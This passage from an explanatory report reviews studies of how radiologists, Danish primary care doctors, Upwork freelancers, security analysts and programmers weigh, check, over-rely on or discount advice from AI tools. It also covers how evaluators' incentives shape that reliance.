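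The two estimates roughly agreed in about a third of cases. When they did not, the radiologist went back to the same X-ray and textbook. One radiologist judged a child's bone age to be eight or nine, then saw that the tool had estimated almost ten. She tried to work out why, found nothing new and kept her answer. An earlier paper on the same hospital, *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), reports that such disagreements made a routine task take longer, but again gives no times.

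In published tests, the tool had agreed with radiologists more than 95% of the time on whether a result was normal or abnormal. They could still have disagreed often about the age itself, because two different estimates can both fall within the normal range for a child. Many of the disagreements that troubled these radiologists may therefore not have changed the diagnosis.

### Why unexplained results raised doubt

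In all three departments, radiologists became less certain when the tool disagreed with them, which was reasonable. If two readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they are both right in 99% of the cases where they agree. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right only half the time.

When the other reader is a colleague, the two can usually settle the matter by talking. Lebovitz describes a radiologist who was worried about a mass on a 2019 mammogram and asked a colleague about it. She told him to zoom in on the patient's 2012 image, where the mass had the same uniform shape. Because she had told him where to look, he could see that the mass had not changed, and he agreed that it was benign.

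The tools at Urbanside gave radiologists no such help. A breast radiologist could not see why the tool had marked some calcifications and not others that looked identical to her. Bone-age radiologists wondered whether the tool gave more weight to the wrist or the fingers, and one began to doubt her own ability to read bone ages. Radiologists normally ask for a second opinion only when they are unsure, but the tools gave one on every case, so some of the doubt arose in cases that had seemed simple.

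### Why only the lung radiologists kept checking

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference came from whether the tool could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time pressure they were under, and how much their other technology allowed them to investigate. Attitudes do not explain it, because radiologists in all three departments had a positive view of AI, and those who assessed bone age had been especially keen to try it.

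The lung tool did well on all three. Finding every nodule was the hardest part of the job, and a circle narrowed the search from the whole chest to one place. Radiologists could then examine that place in several ways on the CT scan. Checking took far less effort than repeating the search.

Breast radiologists also received a precise location, but they struggled more to decide whether abnormal tissue was malignant than to find it, and a star or triangle did not help them decide. Time pressure made this harder, because one extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to a day with 100 patients.

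Time pressure is a weaker explanation for bone age, since a radiologist might do only seven or eight of these assessments in a day. The tool gave one number for the whole hand, so checking it meant repeating the comparison with the textbook, which was as much work as the original task. The developers had published a way to map the areas that most influenced the estimate, but Urbanside had not installed it. With such a map, radiologists might have been able to answer the question about the wrist and fingers, but not to tell whether the estimate was right.

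These explanations are plausible, but three departments are too few to test them. The departments differed in disease, type of image, workload and tool, so any of these differences could explain the result. The bone-age tool had also arrived only in 2018, while the other departments had used theirs for years, so its users might have developed better ways of checking it later.

### Ignoring the tool and accepting it

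Lebovitz and colleagues write that the breast and bone-age radiologists either ignored the AI or accepted it without much reflection. In almost all the cases they describe, the radiologists ignored it. The clearest sign of acceptance is in Lebovitz's earlier paper, where the radiologist who rejected the estimate of almost ten said she sometimes adjusted her answer towards the tool's.

Adjusting in this way can be reasonable. Averaging two estimates reduces the typical error by about 29% if their errors are independent and of similar size. The benefit is smaller when both estimates come from the same X-ray, but a radiologist who had seen the published results could sensibly have moved part of the way towards the tool's estimate without knowing its reasons. Keeping the original estimate unchanged looks like mild under-reliance, while adopting the tool's estimate without looking at the X-ray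 again would have risked over-reliance.

The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a mammography study in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experts were generally harder to mislead, but they were misled as easily as trainees when the AI wrongly downgraded a finding that should have been reported. People who cannot tell good results from bad ones will reject some good ones or accept some bad ones, depending on whether they tend to doubt or trust the tool.

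The study did not track patient outcomes, so it is not known how often the Urbanside radiologists were wrong to ignore their tools. In one case, a radiologist recalled a woman for more images because of an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged it benign. Following the tool would have spared her the second visit. But most recalls after screening end with a benign finding, and one case is little evidence of how many cancers the radiologists would miss if they relied on the tool to decide whom to recall.

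Radiologists have a better argument for ignoring many of the breast tool's marks. Cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so even an accurate tool will produce mostly false alarms, as the sepsis alerts did. Dismissing a mark on tissue that has not changed in years is probably right. Dismissing marks out of habit is riskier. One radiologist admitted that the tool detected small calcifications better than she did.

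Urbanside was also an unusual hospital, with plenty of resources, world-leading specialists, and trainees to whom the radiologists regularly explained their thinking. Lebovitz and colleagues expect less careful use of AI tools in hospitals with fewer resources and lower standards of care.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers could measure accuracy because they chose the cases and compared every answer with a standard. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert, gave the probability of each condition but no explanation. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They then gave their own probabilities and said whether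 they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The researchers used three designs, partly to find out how each radiologist would read the same patient with and without AI:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

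Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main analysis covered two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI agreed with the standard better than 78% of the participants did. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its output with a radiologist's own reading would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the participants' answers and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. It also made them about 4% slower, or roughly seven seconds per patient. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%, which directly measures the value of private information.

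Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a very low probability of disease, and worse when it gave a middling one. AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure. Among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong, it worsened correct assessments more often than it improved incorrect ones.

### How much weight the radiologists gave the AI

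Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two opinions. They worked with odds, the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that the patient does not. Their best-fitting model is approximately

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI evidence).

The AI evidence is the factor by which the AI's result, taken alone, should multiply the odds of disease. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% and the AI evidence is ten. If the two opinions were independent, giving both full weight would raise the chance to 71%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to about 35%.

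Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain why its advice sometimes made radiologists less accurate, because even too small an adjustment in the right direction brings them closer to the right answer. Their second mistake was to treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the chance at 60%. The AI analyses the same shadow and gives 30%. Taken alone, 30% is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise the estimate to about 67%. But if the shadow is the only reason for suspicion and the AI is better at reading shadows, the radiologist should lower it. In 22.5% of the readings, ignoring the overlap in evidence meant adjusting the estimate in the wrong direction.

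So the same person can rely on an AI too little in general and still let it mislead them in particular cases. The lung radiologists at Urbanside may have made a related mistake when they felt reassured that the tool, like them, had found nothing, because a blurry scan can lead both to miss the same nodule.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Martin reanalyzed the same data and found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately.

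### Dividing cases between radiologist and AI

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's assessment with their own, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way for software to use the AI's probability to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. They valued a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of missing a case.

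For airspace opacity, the AI alone should read almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the share of cases sent to radiologists should rise, up to about 51%, and most of those radiologists should not see the AI's result. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the most accurate division of cases results in fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

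When the AI's probability was very low, showing it to radiologists helped them, but the AI alone did better still. When the probability was in the middle of the range, radiologists did better without it. A radiologist with AI is therefore the best choice in few cases. Many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the information correctly, so this conclusion assumes that training would not correct their mistakes in combining it.

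A hospital would find this harder to put into practice than the calculation suggests. The calculation considers one condition at a time, but a radiologist who has to check an X-ray for a heart problem must open it even if the AI has already ruled out an opacity, so much of the saving could disappear. Radiologists would also learn that the software sends them the difficult cases, which might change how they read those cases. The AI is scored against expert opinion, so if it was right when all five experts were wrong, it would be marked wrong.

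Breast screening programmes have tested less drastic divisions of labour. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation with more than 280,000 mammograms from programmes in which two people normally read each one. The AI replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first, and a second person read the rest. This reduced second readings by up to 87% while maintaining performance. In a real screening service, two people read each mammogram as usual, and an arbitrator then reviewed any that the AI had flagged but both readers had cleared. This extra review found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few additional recalls. In both arrangements, a disagreement with the AI leads to another human opinion, so no reader has to resolve it alone in three minutes.

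The same review also describes a study of 61 readers and 360 prostate MRI scans in which ordinary AI assistance raised the readers' AUC from 0.882 to 0.916. The result from chest X-rays therefore does not hold for every tool and task.

### Use of more recent tools

The Urbanside observations date from 2019, the year CheXpert was published. One part of the chest X-ray experiment took place in the first five months of 2022, according to the trial registration, Agarwal (2023), *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*. Today's tools may be more accurate, and radiologists have had longer to get used to them. The participants in the experiment had only instructions and 50 example cases to learn from, with no feedback on real patients.

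Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed a tool in daily use for five years. It detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, on CT scans. A large US health system introduced it between 2019 and 2022, and the data cover 117,063 scans from before and after. When the tool detects a clot, it displays an orange alert and the most relevant slice of the scan, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Like the circles on the lung scans at Urbanside, the display shows the radiologist where to look.

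Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. The fall happened without a relaunch or a new kind of explanation. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether radiologists had learned that the tool was usually right or had stopped checking it carefully. Staff turnover may also have contributed, since the average radiologist appeared in the data for less than two years.

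Fear of blame is another possible reason. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises a study in which potential jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a finding if the AI had flagged it. Showing them figures on the AI's accuracy made this less likely. A radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to accept doubtful positive results, even if the patient then receives unnecessary treatment.

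Despite the overall fall, radiologists varied widely. In the fifth year, those who disagreed most still rejected about half of the positive results, while the median radiologist rejected none. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because a radiologist reading at the median rate would see only about seven positive results a year.

Records of when radiologists moved the cursor over the key image give only a rough idea of who was checking, because a radiologist can study a scan without hovering over the alert. Radiologists who hovered for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the tool's positive results 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely hovered and among those who hovered most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely hovered were bypassing the tool, while those who hovered most often were examining its results closely. If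 so, opposite habits can produce the same override rate, as they may have in the breast and lung departments at Urbanside.

Even with better displays, radiologists can be unsure how to interpret what an AI flags. In Knowable Magazine's 2026 article on AI in radiology, Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on the subject, says he still has to wonder whether a flagged area is abnormal or whether the AI has detected something he cannot see. Heat maps can also point to the wrong place. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a test in which some methods of producing them located disease on chest X-rays very poorly.

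Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, recommended in an interview with Knowable Magazine that hospitals track how often each radiologist agrees with a tool. If a tool is right 95% of the time and a radiologist accepts 99 of every 100 results, at least four of the accepted results are wrong. A radiologist who accepts 95 may still be accepting some wrong results and rejecting some correct ones, so a hospital would also need to check a sample of disagreements against later scans or a panel's opinion.

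## Danish doctors and online workers who discounted advice because it came from an AI

When a hospital or shop introduces a tool, it usually changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell why people ignore the advice. Two recent experiments kept the advice the same and changed one other thing. In Denmark, researchers labelled a test result as coming from an AI for some doctors and from an equally accurate, familiar test for others. On the freelance platform Upwork, an economist varied whether an evaluator could see how often workers took an AI's advice.

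### One result, two labels

Antibiotics cure bacterial urinary tract infections but not several other conditions with similar symptoms. A laboratory culture takes two to four days to show whether a patient has a bacterial infection. In the meantime, many doctors use a dipstick, a quick urine test that is often wrong.

In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care doctors six invented cases each. For each case, doctors read the patient's age, symptoms and other conditions, estimated the chance of an infection and decided whether to prescribe. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again. The difference between the two estimates measures how much the result changed the doctor's belief.

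Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 193 doctors to receive a result from a dipstick and 179 to receive one from a hypothetical AI tool, which predicted the culture result from the patient's medical records and the dipstick. They gave both groups the same accuracy figures. Either test would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of those without one.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance of infection. Among 200 such patients, 100 have an infection and 80 of them test positive. Of the 100 without an infection, 40 also test positive. So 80 of the 120 patients with a positive result are infected, and the doctor should raise the estimate to 67%. Only 20 of the 80 patients with a negative result are infected, so after a negative result the estimate should fall to 25%. In general,

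final odds = first odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for a positive result and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for a negative one. The negative result is more informative, and the label makes no difference to the calculation.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight the doctors actually gave each result. For a doctor who starts at 50%, their estimates imply these final beliefs:

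| Result | Correct belief | Belief after a dipstick | Belief after the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The doctors used the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI, they changed their estimates by about 15 percentage points in either direction, as if positive and negative results were equally informative. Across all cases, the dipstick changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 points and the AI by 10.9, or 41% less.

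### The doctors who ignored the AI

Much of the gap came from doctors who hardly responded to the results. In the AI group, 34% changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. The rest of the AI group responded to positive results about as strongly as the rest of the dipstick group. That comparison favors the AI, because it excludes the least responsive third of the AI group but only 7% of the dipstick group. Even the more responsive doctors gave negative AI results too little weight.

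The researchers used Danish registers to compare the clinics of doctors who used the AI with those of doctors who ignored it. Doctors who ignored it were more likely to work in clinics that relied heavily on phone consultations and rarely used microscopes. Weaker evidence suggested that their clinics also held fewer email and video consultations. Age, sex, clinic size, familiarity with generative AI and several measures of how well the doctor or clinic prescribed antibiotics did not predict who ignored the tool. With 25 characteristics tested, one or two apparent links could easily be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that only the weakest doctors, or only the best, reject AI.

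The doctors also described in their own words what they had considered. Those who used the AI were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on, while those who ignored it were more likely to call it a black box or express general distrust, such as "I don't trust AI yet". Both groups reported understanding how the tool worked about equally well, but those who ignored it were less convinced that its data were informative and that it analysed them well. The doctors gave all these answers after judging the cases, so some may be justifications rather than the reasons for their decisions.

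None of the Danish doctors mentioned legal liability. Denmark compensates injured patients without blaming individual doctors, and lawsuits are very rare. Doctors in the United States might have answered differently, since potential jurors there judged radiologists more harshly for missing something an AI had flagged.

### Bias or reasonable doubt

These doctors discounted the AI's advice without having seen it make a mistake, unlike the forecasters who showed algorithm aversion after watching a model err. They knew the dipstick from training and practice, but they had only a printed accuracy figure for the AI, which nobody had used. Unlike the allocators at Tapestry, they also had no colleagues who had tested it.

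Suppose a doctor thinks the AI might be worthless, giving positive results at random but at the same overall rate as a working tool. If the doctor's initial belief is 50%, they should reduce every change of belief by the probability that the tool is worthless. A 41% discount is therefore justified if the doctor thinks there is a 41% chance that the tool does not work.

That much doubt is strange for a tool the researchers had asked doctors to treat as clinically approved, but it would be less strange for a real product. Some outside tests of the original Epic sepsis model found it did no better than guessing. The doctors who ignored the AI altogether are harder to defend. A doctor whose estimate starts at 50% and moves by less than three percentage points is acting as if the tool had more than an 80% chance of being worthless.

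Doctors had another legitimate reason to adjust their estimates less for the AI's advice than for a dipstick reading. The AI used the patient's records, and the doctors had already considered some of that information, such as diabetes and current prescriptions, in their first estimate, while a dipstick reading was entirely new to them. But the AI also used past laboratory results, hospital stays and other records that the doctors had not seen, so the overlap probably explains only part of the discount.

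The doctors do not seem to have thought the AI's stated accuracy was worse than a dipstick's. Before the experiment, they believed on average that a dipstick detects 76% of infections and correctly clears 50% of healthy patients, so the AI's stated figures should have looked slightly better to them. Among the 94 doctors who had rated the dipstick below the stated figures on both measures, the AI still changed beliefs by 5.5 points less than the dipstick did.

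Overconfidence alone can't explain the gap either. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people underused AI predictions more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. But Danish doctors who overrated their own judgement should have discounted the dipstick too, and they didn't.

General doubt also fails to explain why the doctors misread negative results in particular. A doctor who doubts the tool should still change their judgment more after a negative result than after a positive one. Huang and colleagues think the difference comes from training, since medical schools teach that a negative dipstick of this kind helps to rule out an infection, and no such rule exists for a new AI tool. They reject the idea that doctors were deliberately cautious for fear of missing an infection, because caution would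 have made the response to negative results smaller than the response to positive ones, not equal to it. That argument is not conclusive, because the correct response to a negative result is larger to begin with, and caution could have reduced it to about the same size.

Whatever the cause, discounting the AI's advice affected treatment. Doctors dropped 40% of their planned prescriptions after a negative dipstick, but only about 25% after a negative AI result. The patients were invented, so nobody can say which prescriptions were wrong, but if the stated accuracy is right, the doctors were prescribing antibiotics to more people who did not need them.

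In a second stage of the experiment, doctors made the opposite error by counting the same evidence twice. They judged three more cases in which an AI result and a dipstick result always agreed. The researchers told some doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick and told others that it had not. The first group should have learned nothing from seeing the dipstick separately, but both groups changed their beliefs by about 21 points. In cases with the same symptoms and an equally accurate AI, the share of positive results that led to a prescription rose from 8.5% to about 17% when doctors also saw the redundant dipstick result. Agarwal and colleagues found the same double counting among radiologists. Showing people what went into a recommendation can therefore make their decisions worse, even when they want to see it. More than three-quarters of the Danish doctors said it was important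 to see the dipstick separately, although fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI.

The Danish doctors in the experiment were using the tool for the first time and got no feedback. They might have accepted more of its advice over time, as did the radiologists who used a tool for detecting blood clots and rejected far fewer of its results by the second year. Some discounting was sensible because the tool was untested. Ignoring its advice completely looks more like a mistake, as does keeping to a planned prescription because the reassuring result came from an AI.

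### Workers who knew an evaluator was watching

The Danish doctors answered a private survey, so they had little reason to worry about how relying on AI would look to others. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, studied that worry directly. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. Workers gave their own answer first and then saw an AI's. If the two differed, they could keep their own or switch. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time.

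The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would receive an offer to repeat it for $20. A recruitment specialist's scores would influence who got the offers. Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups:

- For one group, the specialist would see only the worker's final accuracy.
- For another, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- The last group had the same arrangement as the second, but Almog also told them he had assured the specialist of every candidate's strong record.

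All the workers knew that the specialist was instructed to score people on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI, so they had a strong reason to use the AI as well as they could.

Workers whose switching was visible used it less. The results for the second and third groups were almost identical, so the table combines them.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
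| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answer correct | 55% | 56% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

For every 100 images, these workers made about four fewer switches and got almost three fewer answers right. They spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also did not become better at spotting the AI's errors. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the results of workers whose switching was hidden, their benefit from the AI fell to almost exactly the level of the other workers.

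Workers under-relied on the AI even when nobody could see whether they switched to its answers. No worker's first answers were as accurate as the AI's, so most would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. About a quarter of those whose switching was hidden beat the AI by combining its answers with their own, compared with 18.5% of those whose switching was visible.

### What the workers feared

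After the task, Almog asked workers to choose whether a sentence in the public feedback on their profile would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Among workers whose switching had been hidden, 12% chose confidence. Almog told the others that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average, and 26% of them chose confidence. He concludes that workers feared relying heavily on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement.

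The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence that visibility changed behaviour. Effort remained the most popular choice in both groups, at 57% and 49%. Almog also reminded the second group that heavy use of AI might worry future employers, which may have created the concern he was trying to measure. Some workers may have disliked looking indecisive, whoever the advice came from, because the specialist would see how often they changed an answer. A group with a human adviser would have helped to separate this from a concern about using AI.

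The workers had some reason to fear a penalty, because many of them imposed one themselves. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score other people's profiles, and paid them partly according to how many correct answers one of those people later gave. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one more wrong answer did.

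This penalty could be rational, since accuracy over 50 images is a noisy measure and an evaluator might think that someone who rarely switches answers is better at judging images. But the next job used the same AI, and people generally did better in this task by accepting more of its advice.

Almog uses a simple model to show what such a penalty does to a worker's choice. Let κ be the chance that the AI is right and *p* the worker's confidence in the first answer. To be as accurate as possible, the worker should switch when *p* is below κ. If each switch carries a penalty λ, measured in correct answers, the worker gets the best score by switching only when

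*p* < κ − λ.

With κ at 85% and a penalty of 0.36, the cut-off falls to 49%. A worker who is 60% sure of an answer should keep it, even though the AI is more likely to be right. Keeping it is a mistake if the aim is accurate labels, but sensible for a worker who expects to be scored this way.

A better explanation would not remove the penalty. If it convinced the worker that a recommendation was 95% likely to be right, the cut-off would rise to 59%, still 36 points too low. Reassurance did not help in the experiment either, as workers who knew that the specialist had heard about their strong records cut their switching as much as the others. Some said the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

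### The earlier study

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had already given the same task to 220 people from the research platform Prolific, with no further work at stake. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their final answer for one randomly chosen image was correct, and learned the result in a short video call afterwards. Half knew that the researcher would also use the call to compare their use of the AI with the average.

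That reduced switching from 44.0% to 39.5% of images, and accuracy from 80.9% to 78.2%. In the group whose AI use was up for review, 42 people said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 in the other group. The 2.7-point loss in accuracy is encouragingly the same as in the Upwork study, but the two studies share a researcher, a task and an AI, so they don't show how large the effect would be in other work.

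In the Prolific study, the whole effect came from participants who were not white, but the larger Upwork study found no clear difference by ethnicity, gender, education or experience. The Prolific comparison was exploratory and divided a small sample, so the difference may have been due to chance.

Doctors may face a similar penalty. Almog cites an experiment by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which physicians rated a colleague's clinical skills lower if that colleague relied on generative AI.

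### When managers penalise people for departing from the AI

Social pressure can also push people to rely on a tool. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could follow an AI's recommendation or use their own judgement, and managers then awarded them bonuses. According to Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025), managers often gave smaller bonuses to people who did not follow the advice, even when their decisions turned out better. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* adds that penalties were especially likely when the decision turned out badly. Decision-makers responded by over-relying on the AI, following its advice even when they had private information that contradicted it.

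TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes the same experiment but doesn't say how large the penalties were, so it is unclear whether this pressure is stronger or weaker than the one on Upwork. The two results are compatible because the observers saw different things. Almog's evaluator saw the total number of switches, each an admission that the worker's first answer might have been wrong. Kremer's managers judged people on whether they had followed the AI and how the decision turned out. People whose decisions turn out badly can blame the tool only if they followed it. Almog mentions work by Alex Albright that suggests judges may use algorithmic recommendations in this way to deflect blame for visible mistakes.

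An analyst could face both pressures from the same manager. The manager may wonder why the analyst is needed if every figure is copied from an AI, but may also ask why the analyst ignored the AI when a forecast goes wrong. Redoing the work and then reporting the tool's number would protect the analyst against both complaints, but it would use up the time the tool was supposed to save.

### What employers can change

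The problems found in the Danish and Upwork studies need different remedies. If people doubt a tool, an employer can show them how it has performed on their own cases and teach them what its results mean. Huang and colleagues also suggest setting the tool's threshold so that positive and negative results are equally informative, because doctors already treat them that way. None of this would help workers who believe the AI is good but fear being seen using it.

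When people avoid following an AI tool because of how it looks to evaluators, their employer has to change what evaluators see or reward. The simplest step is to judge people on their results and keep individual reliance rates out of performance reviews. If a hospital tracks how often each radiologist agrees with a tool, as Kottler recommends, using those rates in reviews may change the behaviour it is trying to measure. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and Satzger, 2025) found that well-designed incentives can improve decisions made with AI, but badly designed ones can distort how people use it and make their decisions worse. A bonus for high adherence, for example, would remove the stigma of following the tool but discourage people from rejecting its errors.

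Managers can also make it normal to use the tool. Almog points to a study by Grimon and Mills of child protection workers deciding which reported families to investigate. Their managers encouraged them to consult an algorithm in team meetings and trained them to recognise what information they had that the algorithm lacked. Decisions improved, and Almog suggests the open encouragement may have reduced the stigma, although the study did not test that explanation separately.

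Some decisions will still need review, and managers tend to look hardest at the ones that went wrong. Kremer and colleagues recommend giving managers better ways to assess the reasons for an override. A manager could randomly sample both recommendations that staff followed and ones they overrode, and check whether each choice made sense given what the person knew at the time. Staff would then have to justify following the tool as well as overriding it.

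## Security analysts and programmers who use AI daily and recheck its output

The Upwork freelancers followed an AI less when an evaluator could see them doing it. Security analysts and programmers often use language models openly, sometimes for hours a day, but still make the final decision themselves. They check, rewrite or discard much of what the models produce. This checking sometimes repeats work the model did correctly and sometimes catches errors that would otherwise reach customers.

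### What security analysts asked GPT-4

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that monitors computer networks for signs of attack. Its analysts investigate alerts, decide which are real and pass on the serious cases. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts volunteered for the trial and could use the model for any work task.

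About 31% of the queries were about commands, such as what an instruction found on a customer's computer would do. In another 22%, analysts asked GPT-4 to write or improve text, such as the description of an incident, and 11% were about scripts and search patterns. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Among the 950 queries about commands, where it would be natural to ask for a verdict, just seven analysts did so, in 3% of the queries.

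Three-quarters of the 532 conversations that went beyond a single query contained only two or three queries. Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, but one analyst sent about 600 of the queries, and 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. No more than 25 analysts used the model in any month, so only a minority had made it part of their daily work.

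### Distrust or a sensible division of labour

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts would rather have evidence they can interpret than recommendations. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that supported the research, describes the result the same way. But the conditions of the trial could explain the result more simply, because GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's own systems, and the company barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

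Suppose an analyst finds a command that downloads a script and schedules it to run every night. GPT-4 could explain this from the text of the command alone. But the command could be an attack or something the customer's own IT staff set up, and only the analyst could find out which. Asking the model for a verdict would be a poor use of it, however much the analyst trusted it.

An explanation is also easier to check than a verdict. GPT-4 usually explained a command part by part, so an analyst could compare each statement with the command and look up any unfamiliar option. Given only a verdict that the command was malicious, the analyst would have had to investigate from scratch to check it.

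The 4% figure probably understates the model's influence on decisions, because its explanations often pointed out suspicious behaviour without being asked. An analyst who asks what a command does, and reads that it tries to log in without a password, has nearly been told that the command is suspicious. Singh and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the answers or observe what analysts did next, so it is unknown how many explanations the analysts rechecked or how many wrong ones they accepted.

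The study therefore only weakly supports its recommendation that security tools should show evidence and leave out labels such as "malicious". A better test would give the model access to the relevant logs and then check whether analysts asked it for verdicts. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes an experimental system that could be used for this test. It searches network logs, extracts evidence and gives a verdict on the alert.

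More recent interviews also fit a division of labour. The 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but thought using them to analyse incidents was not yet feasible. They said the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of their organisations. They blamed this more on their own centres' lack of readiness than on the models, and worried about colleagues relying on the models too much.

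Even routine writing needs checking. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. The study found that fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Analysts who wrote the summaries with a model could save effort and produce clearer text. This makes sense because someone who has just investigated an incident can spot a missing detail without repeating the investigation.

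Few of the eSentire analysts seem to have stopped using GPT-4 because of errors. Thirteen used it for only one or two months, and nine of them showed no sign of frustration. Three stopped after apparent trouble, including one who received two wrong answers in a row and one whose request the model refused. Two other analysts encountered errors but kept using it for months. The logs cannot show why anyone stopped. However, unlike the forecasters who had to accept or reject a statistical model outright, these analysts could ignore a bad answer and still ask another question.

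### What programmers say about trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year. The share who said they used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The training company Ardan Labs puts the 2026 share at 83% in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), although Our World in Data notes that the question had changed by then. Of those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

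Developers' trust in AI fell in 2025 while their use of it rose. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that 29% trusted the accuracy of AI, down from 40%. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports a fall from 43% to 33% in the same survey.

In 2026, Stack Overflow replaced the question about accuracy with one about when people trust AI. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these answers from about 14,300 people:

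| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow reports that trust in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, counting everyone who trusts it for something. The two years are not comparable, because a programmer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could have chosen the first answer in the table in 2026 without changing their mind. The respondents also volunteered, so they may not represent programmers in general. Still, almost half of them said their trust depended on how easily they could check the result, which is reasonable for a tool that is sometimes wrong.

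The most common complaint in 2025 was about answers that were "almost right, but not quite". According to ADTmag (2026), 66% of respondents had this problem and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Stack Overflow's own announcement reverses the two percentages. Respondents were describing the models of mid-2025, and newer ones may produce fewer answers of this kind.

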